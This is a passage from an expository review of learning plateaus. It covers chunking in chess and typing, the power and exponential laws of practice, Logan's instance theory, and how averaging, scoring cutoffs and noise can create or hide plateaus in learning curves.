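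A study can miss plateaus that only some learners have. If one learner in ten stalls for a month, a study of ten learners has about a 35% chance of including none who stall, and a class average could hide the one who does. Dropout can also hide plateaus. The US Army commissioned Mullins's work because so many trainees dropped out of its Morse course. A student who stalls and leaves counts as a failure, although she might have improved again had she stayed. The learners who finish, and so have complete learning curves, are probably the ones least likely to have stalled.

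Keller's and Taylor's evidence also comes from telegraphy, and mostly from courses designed to keep students improving, so it cannot rule out plateaus among people who teach themselves or who practise for years without a coach. Swift and Book both recorded flat stretches in typewriting. They blamed a lack of effort, but a month without gains is a plateau whether it comes from boredom or from the structure of the skill. The claim that plateaus never occur is therefore much too strong.

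The evidence better supports the claim that a plateau is not a necessary stage. Researchers who trained people in the skill Bryan and Harter studied could not reliably reproduce the pattern, and the one sticking point in Keller's course came when the task changed. If every receiver had to go through a stall, it should have been easy to find again. The case would be stronger with week-by-week records of individuals from their first letters to expert speed, because a learner who stops at ten words a minute never reaches the level at which the Brookville students stalled.

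Bryan and Harter's explanation is in more doubt than the plateau itself. Tulloss's comparison counts against it, and Swift, Book, Batson and Koch each offered a cause that does not depend on it. But they were not all explaining the same plateaus, and none of them experimentally tested the hierarchy against a rival explanation in the same learners. The theory could also be partly right, since experts may well work in larger units than beginners do even if forming those units never delays learning.

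According to the online textbook chapter *Motor Activity*, Paul Fitts and Michael Posner denied in their 1967 textbook on human performance that skill learning has plateaus at all. The chapter agrees with them, citing Keller's phrase "phantom plateau". But Keller's evidence showed only that a good course could teach people Morse code without the well-known plateau. It did not rule out plateaus in other cases, such as a typist whose speed stays at 40 words a minute for a month.

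## How small skills combine into larger ones: chunking and its rivals

Despite doubts about Bryan and Harter's curves, psychologists in the 1970s took up the idea behind their hierarchy of habits, that practice turns small units into larger ones, and called it chunking. A chunk is a group of elements that practice has made into a single unit of perception, memory or action, such as the word "that" for a fluent reader of English. Studies of chess players, typists and one student with a remarkable memory for digits provide good evidence that chunks exist. The evidence that forming them makes a learner stall is much weaker.

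### Chess positions and strings of digits

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at his first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly. This suggests that the master's advantage came from knowing arrangements that come up in play, not simply from a better memory. He could remember each arrangement, such as a castled king behind its pawns, as a single unit.

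To find out which pieces belonged to the same chunk, Chase and Simon also asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view. Players glanced at the position, put down a few pieces and glanced again. Pieces placed after the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds and tended to be related, for example because one defended the other. Chase and Simon therefore treated a pause of more than two seconds in the memory task as the start of a new chunk.

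The master recalled larger chunks than the beginner, and also more of them. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory, in which everyone can hold the same small number of chunks and experts' chunks are just larger. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a familiar pair of pieces sometimes appears by chance.

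Chess masters have had years of practice that nobody recorded. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon watched a memory skill develop from the beginning. In 1980 they described an undergraduate, S.F., who listened to digits at one per second and repeated them in order. If he got a list right, the next was one digit longer, and if he made a mistake it was one digit shorter. He practised for about 230 hours over a year and a half, and his span rose from 7 digits to 79. (Two students in a 1929 study had reached 14 after about 50 hours.)

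S.F. was a keen runner, and he heard the digits as running times. He would remember 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile, and he used ages and dates for digits that made no plausible time. When the researchers gave him consonants instead, his span fell back to about six. Practice had taught him to turn digits into things he already knew, but it had not enlarged his short-term memory.

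His progress stalled at about four running times, when he could no longer keep them in order, and resumed once he began to combine the groups into larger groups. The plateau came at one step of a hierarchy, much as Bryan and Harter would have expected. But a new method ended it, and nothing in the case suggests that he first had to wait for his running times to become automatic. The case is also the record of only one unusual student.

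### Why chunking slows learning down smoothly

The power law of practice describes the usual shrinking of gains in speed with the formula

T = A + B·N^(−a)

T is the time a person takes on trial N, and A is the asymptote. B is the time that practice can remove, so the first trial takes A + B. The exponent a sets how fast practice removes it. With A = 1 second, B = 8 seconds and a = 1/3, the first trial takes 9 seconds, the 8th takes 5, the 64th takes 3 and the 512th takes 2. A plot of the logarithm of T − A against the logarithm of N is a straight line.

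Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom brought the power law of practice to psychologists' attention in a chapter for Anderson's *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition* (1981). They traced the law back to a 1926 study in which people drew paths through mazes they could see only in a mirror, and argued that it holds for all kinds of practice, not just skills of hand and eye. Averaging can change the shape of a learning curve, so a group's average may follow a power law even if each person's curve does not. Newell and Rosenbloom thought such a widespread pattern suggested a common mechanism, and proposed chunking.

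They needed three assumptions, which Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, set out again. A person processes a chunk faster than its separate parts. She learns new chunks at a constant average rate. And large patterns recur less often than small ones. A simplified version of the derivation, leaving out the asymptote A, goes like this:

1. Suppose a task has M elements and the learner's chunks contain s elements each. She needs M/s chunks to do it. If each chunk takes time k, then T = kM/s.
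2. She learns λ new chunks per second of practice. A trial lasts T seconds, so she learns λT chunks per trial.
3. There are many more large patterns than small ones, and she meets each of them less often. Suppose the number of chunks she needs in order to work in groups of size s is C = c·sᑫ, where c and q are positive constants.
4. As her chunks grow she therefore needs more new ones for each increase in s, while her shorter trials give her less time to learn them. In symbols, cq·s^(q−1)·ds/dN = λkM/s.
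5. Solving this equation for large N shows that s grows in proportion to N^(1/(q+1)). T is inversely proportional to s, so it falls in proportion to N^(−1/(q+1)).

That is a power law with a = 1/(q+1). If q is 2, the exponent is 1/3, as in the example above.

Rosenbloom and Newell tried the idea on a laboratory task with ten lights and ten buttons. On each trial some of the lights come on, and the person presses the matching buttons as fast as possible. There are 1,023 patterns with at least one light on. A particular on-off setting of two lights turns up on about one trial in four, but a particular setting of all ten turns up on only one in 1,023. The number of patterns roughly doubles with each added light instead of growing as a power of s, so the derivation gives a curve that only resembles a power law.

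Their computer model combined any two patterns it had processed in succession into a new chunk. The full model took too much computing to run for long, so they used a quicker simulation, which counted 13 computing cycles for each trial plus 31 for each pattern used. A trial handled as five patterns took 168 cycles, and one handled as a single pattern took 44. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the average number of cycles per trial fell along a curve close to a power law, as human times had in an earlier experiment of about the same length.

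To get a human-looking curve, Rosenbloom and Newell had to assume that the model learned only 1% of the chunks it could have learned. Otherwise it would have mastered every pattern within about four passes through the set. The simulation is good evidence that chunking can produce such a curve, but weak evidence that it does so in humans.

The derived curve contains no plateau. Every new chunk saves time as soon as its pattern comes up again, and the learner keeps picking up both small and large ones. A typist who has learned to type "the" as a unit types the next "the" faster, even if she can't yet do the same with "there". Her progress slows because useful new chunks get scarcer. It would stop and start again only if something temporarily kept new chunks from helping her.

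Real records do contain interruptions, but chunking need not be the cause. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009), which describes long practice at a simple assembly task, concludes that the power law is only a first approximation and that completion times also drifted up and down in longer trends. A close analysis of one slump traced it to a mismatch between the level of skill and the work environment. That would happen, for instance, if a worker became so fast that the placement of the parts slowed her down.

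### When a faster method stays hidden behind a slower one

A new chunk can fail to help because an older method is still available and quicker. In an invented example, a learner can read a Morse word either by spelling it out letter by letter or by recognising the sound of the whole word. The letter route always takes her 2.0 seconds. The word route takes 3.0 seconds at first and gets faster each week. She tries both at once and reads each word by whichever route is faster.

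| Week | Letter route (seconds) | Word route (seconds) | Observed time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For three weeks her score does not move, although her word route gets 0.8 seconds faster. This is hidden progress in the strict sense, because the same improvement that does not show in her score in week 3 produces the gain in week 4. The word route improves by 0.4 seconds every week, with no sudden change between weeks 3 and 4.

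The example works only under three assumptions. The letter route has already stopped improving, the word route improves even while it supplies none of the answers, and the word route takes the same time for every word in a given week. The last is the least realistic. Suppose the word route's times vary from word to word with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. By week 3 it would beat the letter route on about three words in ten, and her average times over the five weeks would be 2.00, 1.99, 1.92, 1.72 and 1.39 seconds. The plateau would be shorter and end more gradually, and her fastest responses would begin to improve before her average did.

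Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, based a theory of practice on a race of this kind. A child first adds 3 and 4 by counting. Each time, she also stores a separate memory of the problem and its answer, which Logan calls an instance. When the problem comes up again, all the stored instances race against each other and against the counting, and the first to finish gives her the answer. She speeds up because the more memories she has, the faster the fastest of them is likely to be, even if neither her counting nor any single memory gets faster. If one memory takes 500 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100, the fastest of five takes about 384 and the fastest of ten about 346. The gains shrink with practice, and Logan showed that they follow a power law.

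Instance theory thus produces the same curve that Newell and Rosenbloom derived from chunking, but without combining anything into larger units. Unlike earlier theories, it also predicts that the standard deviation of a person's times falls with the same exponent as the average.

Logan's race between calculation and memory does not normally produce a plateau, even though it resembles the two-route example. He simulated calculations averaging between 350 and 450 milliseconds and memories averaging 400 or 500, with up to 32 encounters per problem. Smooth power curves fitted the results almost perfectly, even when a single memory was slower than the calculation. Because memories vary in speed and accumulate with practice, one of them soon finishes before the calculation does. Across all the simulations, memory supplied the answer 79% of the time by the sixteenth encounter.

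A fast, consistent calculation did slow the learner's improvement, however. When the slower memories raced against a calculation that averaged 350 milliseconds and varied little, the exponent was 0.185, compared with 0.309 for the memories alone. Each doubling of practice therefore removed about 12% of the time above the asymptote instead of 19%. An effective old method can thus make progress look poor, but it hides progress completely only if the new method starts out much slower and rarely happens to finish first.

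People may not run both methods at once. Timothy Rickard, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, gave people invented arithmetic problems over and over. By about the 60th exposure to a problem, they had switched completely from working out the answer to remembering it. The power law fit their times for each method separately, but not their times as a whole. Rickard attributes this to limits on attention, which let a person use only one method at a time. If he is right, the Morse learner has to choose between working letter by letter and recognizing the whole word. While letters are the safer choice, she may get little practice at recognizing the word, and she could stay at 2.0 seconds indefinitely.

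Logan and Rickard disagree with Bryan and Harter about what holds a beginner back. In the 1899 theory it is a lack of attention, whereas in Logan's it is a lack of memories of the particular problems in front of her. If Logan is right, practising "train" should help a telegrapher little with "drain", whereas better letter habits would help her with both. Logan and Rickard each found that learning was largely limited to the practised items. Their tasks favour that result, since an arithmetic answer is easy to memorise whole, while a telegrapher meets new words all day. Still, *Motor control for instance* reports that researchers have since extended Logan's theory to reading and typewriting, and applies it to actions as basic as moving a hand.

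### Two levels of control in typing

Typing offers a better test of hierarchy, because words and keystrokes can be observed separately. Logan and Matthew Crump proposed that a skilled typist works with two loops. The outer loop turns the text into words and passes them one at a time to the inner loop, which turns each word into an ordered series of keystrokes. The typist checks the words on the screen and the keystrokes by feel.

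In a 2010 experiment, Logan and Crump had a computer secretly correct some of the typists' errors on the screen and insert errors where they had typed correctly. The typists tended to accept what they saw, taking the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrected ones. But their typing slowed down after real errors, even those the computer had corrected, and not after inserted ones. It is hard to explain both the typists' judgments and the timing of their keystrokes with a single level of control.

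Yamaguchi and Logan (2014), in *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, studied skilled typing by disrupting it. Their first experiment used 24 students who averaged 83 words a minute and had been typing for about ten years. The students typed single words of three to five letters, both intact and with the letters scrambled. The researchers measured the delay before the first keystroke and the intervals between later ones. If typists plan an intact word as one chunk but have to plan a scrambled word letter by letter, extra letters should add little to the initial delay for intact words but lengthen it for scrambled ones.

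The researchers also printed white lines over some of the words to make them harder to read. This should slow a typist only at the start if she takes in the whole word before typing, but at every key if she reads as she goes. In another experiment, the students typed while holding other material in memory, to test how much memory a word took up. Yamaguchi and Logan concluded that skilled typists chunk words when reading them, holding them in memory and planning the movements, and that scrambling the letters prevents this chunking.

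To disrupt the keystrokes, the researchers then had the students type on a laser keyboard, which projects an image of the keys onto a flat surface. Typists can't feel the edges of the keys, so they have to attend to where their fingers go, and they type much more slowly. Yet the students planned the same number of chunks and held the same number of items in memory. They still handled words as wholes even though their keystrokes were no longer automatic.

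This result counts against Bryan and Harter's view that higher habits depend on lower ones needing no attention, but does not refute it. These typists had formed their word habits years before, and a person may need automatic keystrokes to form a habit but not to keep using it. In separate experiments on memory chunking, Yamaguchi and Logan found that skilled typists formed lasting chunks when the same material came up on six consecutive trials. If one chunk can form that quickly, a plateau of several weeks would have to reflect the number of chunks a learner needs rather than the time it takes to form one, and each chunk would help her as she formed it.

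### Fast typing without larger units

Timothy Salthouse, who studied transcription typing in the 1980s, thought psychologists overstated the role of chunks. Skilled typists slow down badly if they can see only one letter of the text at a time, and early researchers inferred from this that typists normally take in whole words and phrases. Mullins reports that Salthouse repeated the test with random letters and found that losing the preview still slowed typists greatly. Random letters contain no words to take in, so typists must get something else from looking ahead.

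His explanation was that they overlap their operations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading a letter, choosing its key and moving the finger each take 0.2 seconds. A typist who finishes one letter before starting the next needs 0.6 seconds per keystroke, which is 20 words a minute at five keystrokes to a word. If she reads the third letter while choosing the key for the second and moving her finger to the key for the first, she makes a keystroke every 0.2 seconds and types 60 words a minute. Her speed triples even though no operation has become faster and no unit has become larger. If she can't see the letters ahead, she slows to 20 words a minute again, whether or not the text makes sense.

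Other findings in Mullins's review count against large units at the level of the fingers. Typists notice many of their errors immediately, not at the end of a word. When they hear a tone signaling them to stop, they stop within one or two letters on average, however long the word is. The researchers Grudin and LaRochelle concluded that typists seldom use units of more than two characters.

Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because expert typists are slower on random letters than on ordinary text even when they can look ahead, so they must gain something from familiar sequences. Mullins also describes a finding that each word has its own rhythm of keystrokes, which persists when the typist speeds up or has weights on her fingers. This could mean that the word is stored as a unit, though the positions of the keys alone would give each word a characteristic rhythm.

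The two-loop theory is consistent with most of this evidence. A typist may plan a word as one chunk but still send her fingers to each key separately, which would let her stop partway through the word. Salthouse's results are strong evidence against the idea that she types a word as a single movement, but much weaker evidence against the idea that she reads and plans it as one chunk.

### What remains of the hierarchy

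Bryan and Harter were right that practised people work in larger units than beginners do. For letters and words, this is among the best-established findings in the psychology of skill, although part of the speed they would have attributed to habits comes from overlapping operations.

The step from words to phrases is less well supported. In an experiment that Mullins cites, touch typists copied meaningful sentences and ungrammatical strings of words at about the same speed, while people who could not touch-type slowed down as the text became less like normal language. If the touch typists had been using phrase habits, they should have slowed down the most. Telegraph receivers may be different, because they cannot look ahead and have more to gain from guessing what comes next.

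A learner also doesn't need word habits to recognise words. In *From perceptual to lexico‐semantic analysis*, Schlaffke, Rüther and colleagues (2015) taught 18 people twelve Morse letters in six sessions over ten days. The learners practised telling three-letter words from nonwords by decoding one letter after another. Brain scans after the training showed activity in areas involved in reading when they judged whether the letters made a word, but not when they only compared the lengths of the tones, although the signals were identical. The learners had acquired a higher level of processing but did not use it automatically. This is another reason why a test that can be passed letter by letter may miss word habits that a receiver already has.

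The weakest part of the theory is the claim that higher habits can't form until lower ones are automatic. Skilled typists keep their word chunks even when they have to attend to their keystrokes, and the learner in Newell and Rosenbloom's model builds chunks of all sizes from the start and never stalls. The claim made the plateau seem inevitable, so without it a plateau needs some other cause, such as an established method that keeps outperforming one the learner is still developing.

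Bryan and Harter's students may have been getting better at recognizing whole words while spelling them out was still faster, but their curves cannot confirm it. Even the separate tests of letters, words and connected text in 1899 recorded only how fast the learner received each kind of material, by whatever route was quickest for him at the time. To detect the hidden improvement, Bryan and Harter would have had to send familiar words too fast for anyone to spell out and count how many he caught each week.

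## How averaging and scoring can create or erase a plateau

A researcher who draws a learning curve has to decide whose results to combine and what to count as success. Either decision can create a plateau in the curve of people who were improving all along, or erase one from the curve of people who were stuck. The power law of practice should be re-examined because the researchers who established it mostly fitted it to group averages.

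### Ten sudden learners and one smooth curve

Suppose ten people are learning to solve a kind of puzzle. Each scores 0 until they suddenly see how to do it, and 1 on every trial from then on. Their first successes come on trials 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 16, 21, 28, 38 and 60. Their average score is 0.4 on trial 10, 0.6 on trial 20, 0.8 on trial 30, 0.9 on trial 40 and 1.0 on trial 60. The average looks like an ordinary learning curve, with large gains early and small ones later, even though nobody learned gradually. With a hundred such people, the steps in the average would be too small to see.

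*Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, a chapter from Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky's textbook on modelling behaviour, gives a less extreme version. The simulated learners perform at chance, 50% correct, until some point in a run of 120 trials, and then improve by a nearly constant amount on each trial. They differ a lot in when they start improving but only a little in how fast they improve. The average of 100 learners rises smoothly from the first trial, along a curve that none of them followed. The simulation copies real results from 1953, when Hayes found almost the same pattern in rats learning to tell a bright stimulus from a dim one.

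Averaging can also produce a plateau that no learner had. Suppose five of the ten puzzle solvers figure out the puzzle around trial 10 and the other five around trial 50. The average rises to 0.5, stays there for about forty trials and then rises to 1. The flat stretch counts as a plateau because there are gains before and after it, although each learner's own curve rises only once. A teacher might see this in a class where half the students have seen the material before.

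Averaging can hide plateaus just as easily. Suppose ten typists practise for 40 weeks, and each one's speed rises by one word a minute every week except during a single four-week stall. If the typists stall one after another, so that exactly one is stuck at any time, the class average rises by 0.9 words a minute every week and shows no sign of the ten plateaus. The average would go flat only if all ten stalled in the same weeks.

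In the old dispute about telegraphy, averaging over people cannot have created Bryan and Harter's plateaus, because they drew a separate curve for each student. A later study that reported only a class average could easily have missed similar plateaus, because students who learn at different speeds would reach the difficult stage in different weeks.

### What an average can still support

In 1956 the American psychologist William Estes worked out when an average curve has the same shape as the individual curves behind it. According to *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, his rule of thumb is that the average keeps the shape if each parameter in the formula (a number that differs between people) either stands alone or only multiplies something that depends on the trial number.

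Averaging preserves the form of some learning curves but not others. If every learner follows a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², with her own a, b and c, the group's average is another quadratic, whose parameters are the averages of theirs. Logarithmic curves, y = a log x, also keep their form. Exponential curves, y = a + b·e^(−cx), do not if learners differ in c, the rate of learning, because c is in the exponent. The average of a fast exponential and a slow one, for example, is not an exponential.

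Estes still saw uses for group curves. One is comparing groups. If one class averages 45 words a minute after 50 hours and another, taught differently, averages 38, the comparison is sound whatever the individual curves look like. An average can also be used to test a theory about individuals. A theorist who thinks that people learn in sudden jumps, at times spread in a certain way, can calculate the average curve this would produce and compare it with the real one. A clear mismatch is evidence against the theory, but a match is much weaker evidence for it, because many different sets of individual curves have the same average. For the same reason, a flat class average is good evidence that the class as a whole gained nothing that week, but some members may have improved while others got worse.

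There are also better ways to average. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* describes five participants of different ability who make more errors as problems get harder, all at the same rate. If the steep part of each person's curve comes at a different level of difficulty, the plain average climbs more gently than any of the five curves. An older remedy, Vincent averaging, comes from the Vincent of the title and averages positions along the horizontal axis instead of heights. For the ten puzzle solvers, that means averaging the trials on which their scores jumped. The result is a single jump at about trial 19, which fairly represents how they learned. But when researchers applied the method to response times, it gave unreliable estimates for some kinds of distribution. With learning curves, someone also has to find the jumps in noisy data first.

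### The power law as a product of averaging

Newell and Rosenbloom compared power and exponential curves in 15 experiments, after averaging over the people in each, and the power curve fitted better every time. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort instead fitted each person's results separately in 17 data sets, on tasks ranging from mental arithmetic to visual search. Sometimes they also separated the results by test item. The exponential curve fitted better for most people and conditions, and they proposed replacing the power law of practice with an exponential law.

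On an exponential curve, each trial cuts the same share of the time that practice can still save. On a power curve, that share falls as practice continues, as if the learner were getting worse at learning.

A hypothetical pair of learners shows how averaging can produce this slowdown. Both begin 8 seconds above their asymptotes. Each trial removes 20% of the fast learner's remaining gap and 2% of the slow learner's, so the first trial shrinks their average gap by 11%. After ten trials, the fast learner has less than a second left to gain, and the next trial shrinks the average gap by only 4%. After twenty trials, the next one shrinks it by 2.3%. Each learner's own rate stays constant, but the average gap shrinks by a smaller percentage each trial because more of the remaining gap belongs to the slow learner.

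Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort's conclusion had two weak points. An exponential might fit better simply because it is the more flexible formula. And people often improve slowly at the very start, which puts a power curve at a disadvantage because it falls steeply on the first few trials. Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, returned to the same 17 data sets to deal with both. They added a delay to each formula. The exponential version is

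T = α + β(τ + 1)/(τ + e^(rN))

T is the typical response time after N trials, α is the asymptote, β is the time that practice can remove and r is the rate of learning. The new parameter, τ, sets the delay. When τ is 0, the formula is an ordinary exponential. With α = 1 second, β = 4 seconds, r = 0.1 and τ = 50, the learner speeds up slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Her typical response time falls by 0.13 seconds over the first ten trials, then by 0.31, 0.64, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.58 seconds over the next five blocks of ten.

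Evans and colleagues estimated everyone's curve together, using each person's results to help estimate the others' without averaging the curves. They then compared formulas by how well each should predict new data, so that a formula gained no advantage just from being flexible. Exponential formulas, with or without a delay, came first in 15 of the 17 data sets. The delayed power curve came first in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the ordinary power curve in none. In total, formulas with a delay came first in 13 data sets.

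The choice of formula changes the estimate of how much a learner can still improve. In one motor task, people learned a complicated sequence of key presses. For one of them, the exponential curve predicted an eventual time of 1.71 seconds, while the power curve predicted 0.11 seconds, which nobody could achieve. If she had reached 1.8 seconds, she would be near her limit according to the exponential curve but could still cut her time by more than 90% according to the power curve.

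Practice curves therefore give weaker support to the theories of chunking and instances. If most individuals do not follow a power law, the derivations by Rosenbloom and Newell and by Logan explain a shape that averaging helped to create. Evans and colleagues think Logan's theory needs re-evaluation for this reason. The evidence that chess players and typists use chunks is unaffected because it does not depend on the shape of the curve.

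Like the slow start of Swift's jugglers, the delay is not a plateau. Neither formula has room for a pause halfway, and Evans and colleagues accept that such pauses happen, for example when someone has exhausted one method and not yet found a better one. Their data sets are also a poor place to look for them. Experimenters usually allow rests and explain the best strategy at the outset, and under those conditions plateaus tend to disappear. (Donner and Hardy had already divided individual curves into several successive pieces instead of fitting one formula throughout.)

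One person's curve can also be an average over many problems. Rickard had people judge whether sums such as F + 9 = O were correct, where the answer is the letter nine places after F. Many of them switched abruptly from counting through the alphabet to remembering the answer, but at a different time for each problem. If the researcher pools all the problems, the same person seems to improve gradually. Evans and colleagues report sharp changes like these in 71% of Rickard's practice series. Even the delayed exponential described these series badly, because in about half of them people occasionally went back to counting after they had switched.

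### Do animals learn suddenly?

In a typical conditioning experiment, a rat hears a tone and then receives a food pellet. After enough repetitions, it goes to the food tray when the tone starts. The traditional theory is that each pairing strengthens an association by a fixed fraction of the strength it still lacks, which produces a smooth exponential curve. In 2004, Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued that the smooth curve comes from averaging across animals. They surveyed individual animals' records from several kinds of conditioning and found that responding usually appeared more abruptly than the traditional theory predicts. On their view, the animal collects evidence about when or how often food follows the signal, and starts responding at close to full strength once it has enough.

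In *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, Harris (2011) tested this with 23 rats over 18 days. On each of 360 trials, a sound or light lasted 30 seconds and ended with a food pellet. Harris counted how often the rat put its head into the food tray during the signal and subtracted the count for the 30 seconds before it. The group's daily average followed an exponential curve almost perfectly, but by Gallistel's argument, this doesn't show how any single rat learned.

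Harris then fitted a Weibull function, a flexible curve that can rise gradually or in a sudden step, to the data from each rat except one that had almost stopped responding. On average, responding took 129 trials, or more than six days of training, to climb from 10% to 90% of its final level, which is hard to call sudden. But 129 is a group average, and individual rats took from 7 to 357 trials, so a few may well have learned as abruptly as Gallistel and his colleagues believed.

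Harris compared the Weibull function with a formula in which learning is gradual but small amounts of it do not show:

R = λ(1 − e^(−kt)) − θ, or 0 if that is negative

R is the rate of responding on trial t, λ is the strength the association will eventually reach, k is the speed of learning and θ is a threshold. Suppose λ is 30, k is 0.01 and θ is 10. The association strengthens fastest on the first trials, but the rat doesn't respond until trial 41, when the strength passes 10. It makes about 9 responses on trial 100 and 16 on trial 200.

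This formula fitted the rats' data as well as the flexible one did. On average, the two accounted for 0.300 and 0.303 of the trial-to-trial variation, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Both figures are low because a trained rat's count still fluctuates from trial to trial in a way no smooth curve can follow. When Harris averaged each rat's results in blocks of five trials, the fits improved to 0.543 and 0.549, still practically equal. A gradual process with a threshold is therefore enough to explain the data, but this doesn't show that a threshold exists, because nobody measured the strength of the association separately from the responding.

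Gallistel's and Harris's theories both include hidden progress. In Gallistel's theory, evidence builds up before the rat responds, and in Harris's, the association builds up. They disagree about whether responding then appears at nearly full strength or grows. In 2008, Kehoe and colleagues measured the size of a blink-like response in individual rabbits and found that it grew continuously.

Harris showed that searching for a sudden change can make gradual learning look sudden. Gallistel's group had published a program that finds the trial on which an animal's responding changes most abruptly. When Harris aligned the records of all 22 rats at that trial and averaged them, responding jumped from one trial to the next, as other researchers had found. He then generated 22 artificial records in which learning was perfectly gradual, added random variation as large as the rats' own, and found the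 same jump when he repeated the analysis. The program tends to choose a point where a low score happens to precede a high one, so these chance increases don't cancel out when the records are aligned there and averaged.

Even the choice of baseline to subtract changed the results. Over the first days, the rats visited the tray less and less often before the signal. When Harris subtracted a fixed first-day baseline from the same data, the average start of responding moved from trial 24 to trial 36, and the climb shortened from 129 trials to 97.

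### How wide is the target?

In *Learning curves*, Bahrick, Fitts and Briggs (1957) examined a bigger choice of this sort, the cutoff used to score tracking skill. Psychologists often measured this skill by time on target, the share of a trial during which the learner kept a pointer inside a marked area. Adams and Reynolds's trainees did this type of task with their wand and revolving wheel. The learner's error can be any distance, but the score records only whether it is smaller than a limit the experimenter picked. Bahrick and his colleagues argued that this arbitrary limit can largely determine the shape of the learning curve and mislead theorists.

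An imaginary learner aims at a mark, and her errors fall evenly on both sides of it in a normal distribution. Their standard deviation starts at 8 centimetres and halves with each month of practice, to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. An attempt counts as a hit if it lands within w centimetres of the mark.

| Standard deviation of her error | Hits with w = 0.1 | Hits with w = 1 | Hits with w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
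| 8 | 1% | 10% | 68% |
| 4 | 2% | 20% | 95% |
| 2 | 4% | 38% | about 100% |
| 1 | 8% | 68% | about 100% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 95% | about 100% |

With the wide target, she seems to have finished learning after two months, although her error then shrinks to a quarter of what it was. This is a ceiling effect, because the score has no room left to rise. The tiny target has a floor effect. Nearly all her attempts in the first months count as misses, so an observer might conclude that she only began to learn near the end. With w = 1, her progress speeds up and then starts to slow.

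The choice of target also affects comparisons between people. Suppose a beginner halves her error from 8 to 4 while a more advanced student halves his from 2 to 1. With w = 1, she gains 10 percentage points and he gains 30. With w = 8, she gains 27 and he gains nothing. A psychologist could therefore argue that beginners learn faster by using w = 8, or that they learn more slowly by using w = 1.

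Mixing the widest and smallest targets can produce a plateau in the middle of the curve, even though neither target does so by itself. Suppose the learner takes half her shots at each and goes on halving her error each month for three more months. Her overall hit rate goes 35, 49, 52, 54, 58, 66, 79, 95 per cent. It barely rises for about three months, though her aim is improving at the same rate as before, because she has mastered the wide target and can't yet hit the small one. School tests and typing courses often mix easy and hard items, and a gap in difficulty between the two groups is enough to produce a plateau.

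The stall in her hit rate is real, and it involves hidden progress by the definition used here, because the same reduction in her error leaves the score unchanged in the third month but raises it in the seventh. The stall can be explained without tiredness, boredom or a change of method, and a different set of targets would remove it.

An all-or-nothing score has a similar effect, as with the telegraph student who needed all five letters to catch a word. Suppose a task has 20 parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If the learner gets each part right 80% of the time, and mistakes in different parts are independent, she completes the whole task correctly 1% of the time. Her success rate rises to 12% at 90% per part, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. The step from 95% to 99% is the smallest per-part improvement, yet it adds the most to her success rate on the whole task. She could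 also improve from 50% to 80% per part and still almost never complete the task correctly. A dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly is partly about the same arithmetic.

The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, and often they aren't. If the learner either concentrates and gets every part right or loses her place and gets every part wrong, 80% on the parts also means 80% on the whole task. So it is safer to count the correct parts directly than to infer their number from the whole-task score.

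### Checking a flat stretch before explaining it

The student typist whose speed has stayed at 40 words a minute can rule out some of these artefacts before she looks for a cause in herself. Her weekly figure covers only her own typing, but it is still an average over passages. Suppose she types easy passages at 50 words a minute and hard ones at 30, and does equal numbers of each. A month later she has improved to 54 and 34, but her course has moved on and seven passages in ten are now hard, so her average is still 40.

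Statisticians call an extreme case of this Simpson's paradox. In 1973 the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and only 35% of the women, yet the individual departments showed no bias against women. One department admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants. Women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The remedy for both the university's figures and the typist's is to compare like with like, keeping the people and the material the same from one date to the next. When a whole class stalls, the teacher should plot each student's scores separately and check that the same students took each test.

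Researchers can check the range of a score by counting how many results lie at or near its top or bottom. If the typist's course awards up to five stars and she gets five every evening, the stars can't show whether she is still improving. A harder test would help, and so would recording the raw quantity behind the score, such as the size of each error instead of whether each attempt was a hit. Draheim and colleagues did this with the Navy's tracking tests by analysing the distance between cursor and target.

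Even a score with no floor or ceiling can stretch some gains and squeeze others. Going from 20 to 24 words a minute saves half a second per word, while going from 60 to 64 saves about a sixteenth of a second. A typist who gains four words a minute every month therefore rises in a straight line on a chart of speed but seems to level off on a chart of time per word. Both charts are correct, but if she isn't changing, she will be flat on both, and on any other scale that keeps the scores in the same order without merging any of them. So when a stretch looks flat on one chart and sloped on another, she has improved, and the only question is how much the gain matters to her.

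Noise in test scores can make steady progress look like a stall. Suppose the typist's speed rises by half a word a minute each week, and her weekly scores scatter around that trend with a standard deviation of three words a minute. She compares her average over the latest four weeks with her average over the four weeks before. The true difference is two words a minute, but the later average has a 17% chance of being no higher. If she makes this comparison six times in a year, on separate eight-week stretches, the chance of at least one false stall is about 68%.

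The amount of scatter may also change as the learner improves. In response-time tasks, scatter shrinks roughly in step with the average, so a slow answer that is ordinary in the first week can be exceptional in the tenth. When Evans and colleagues allowed for the greater early scatter in one of Rickard's series, they found that two early answers that looked very slow on the chart were less surprising than three later ones.

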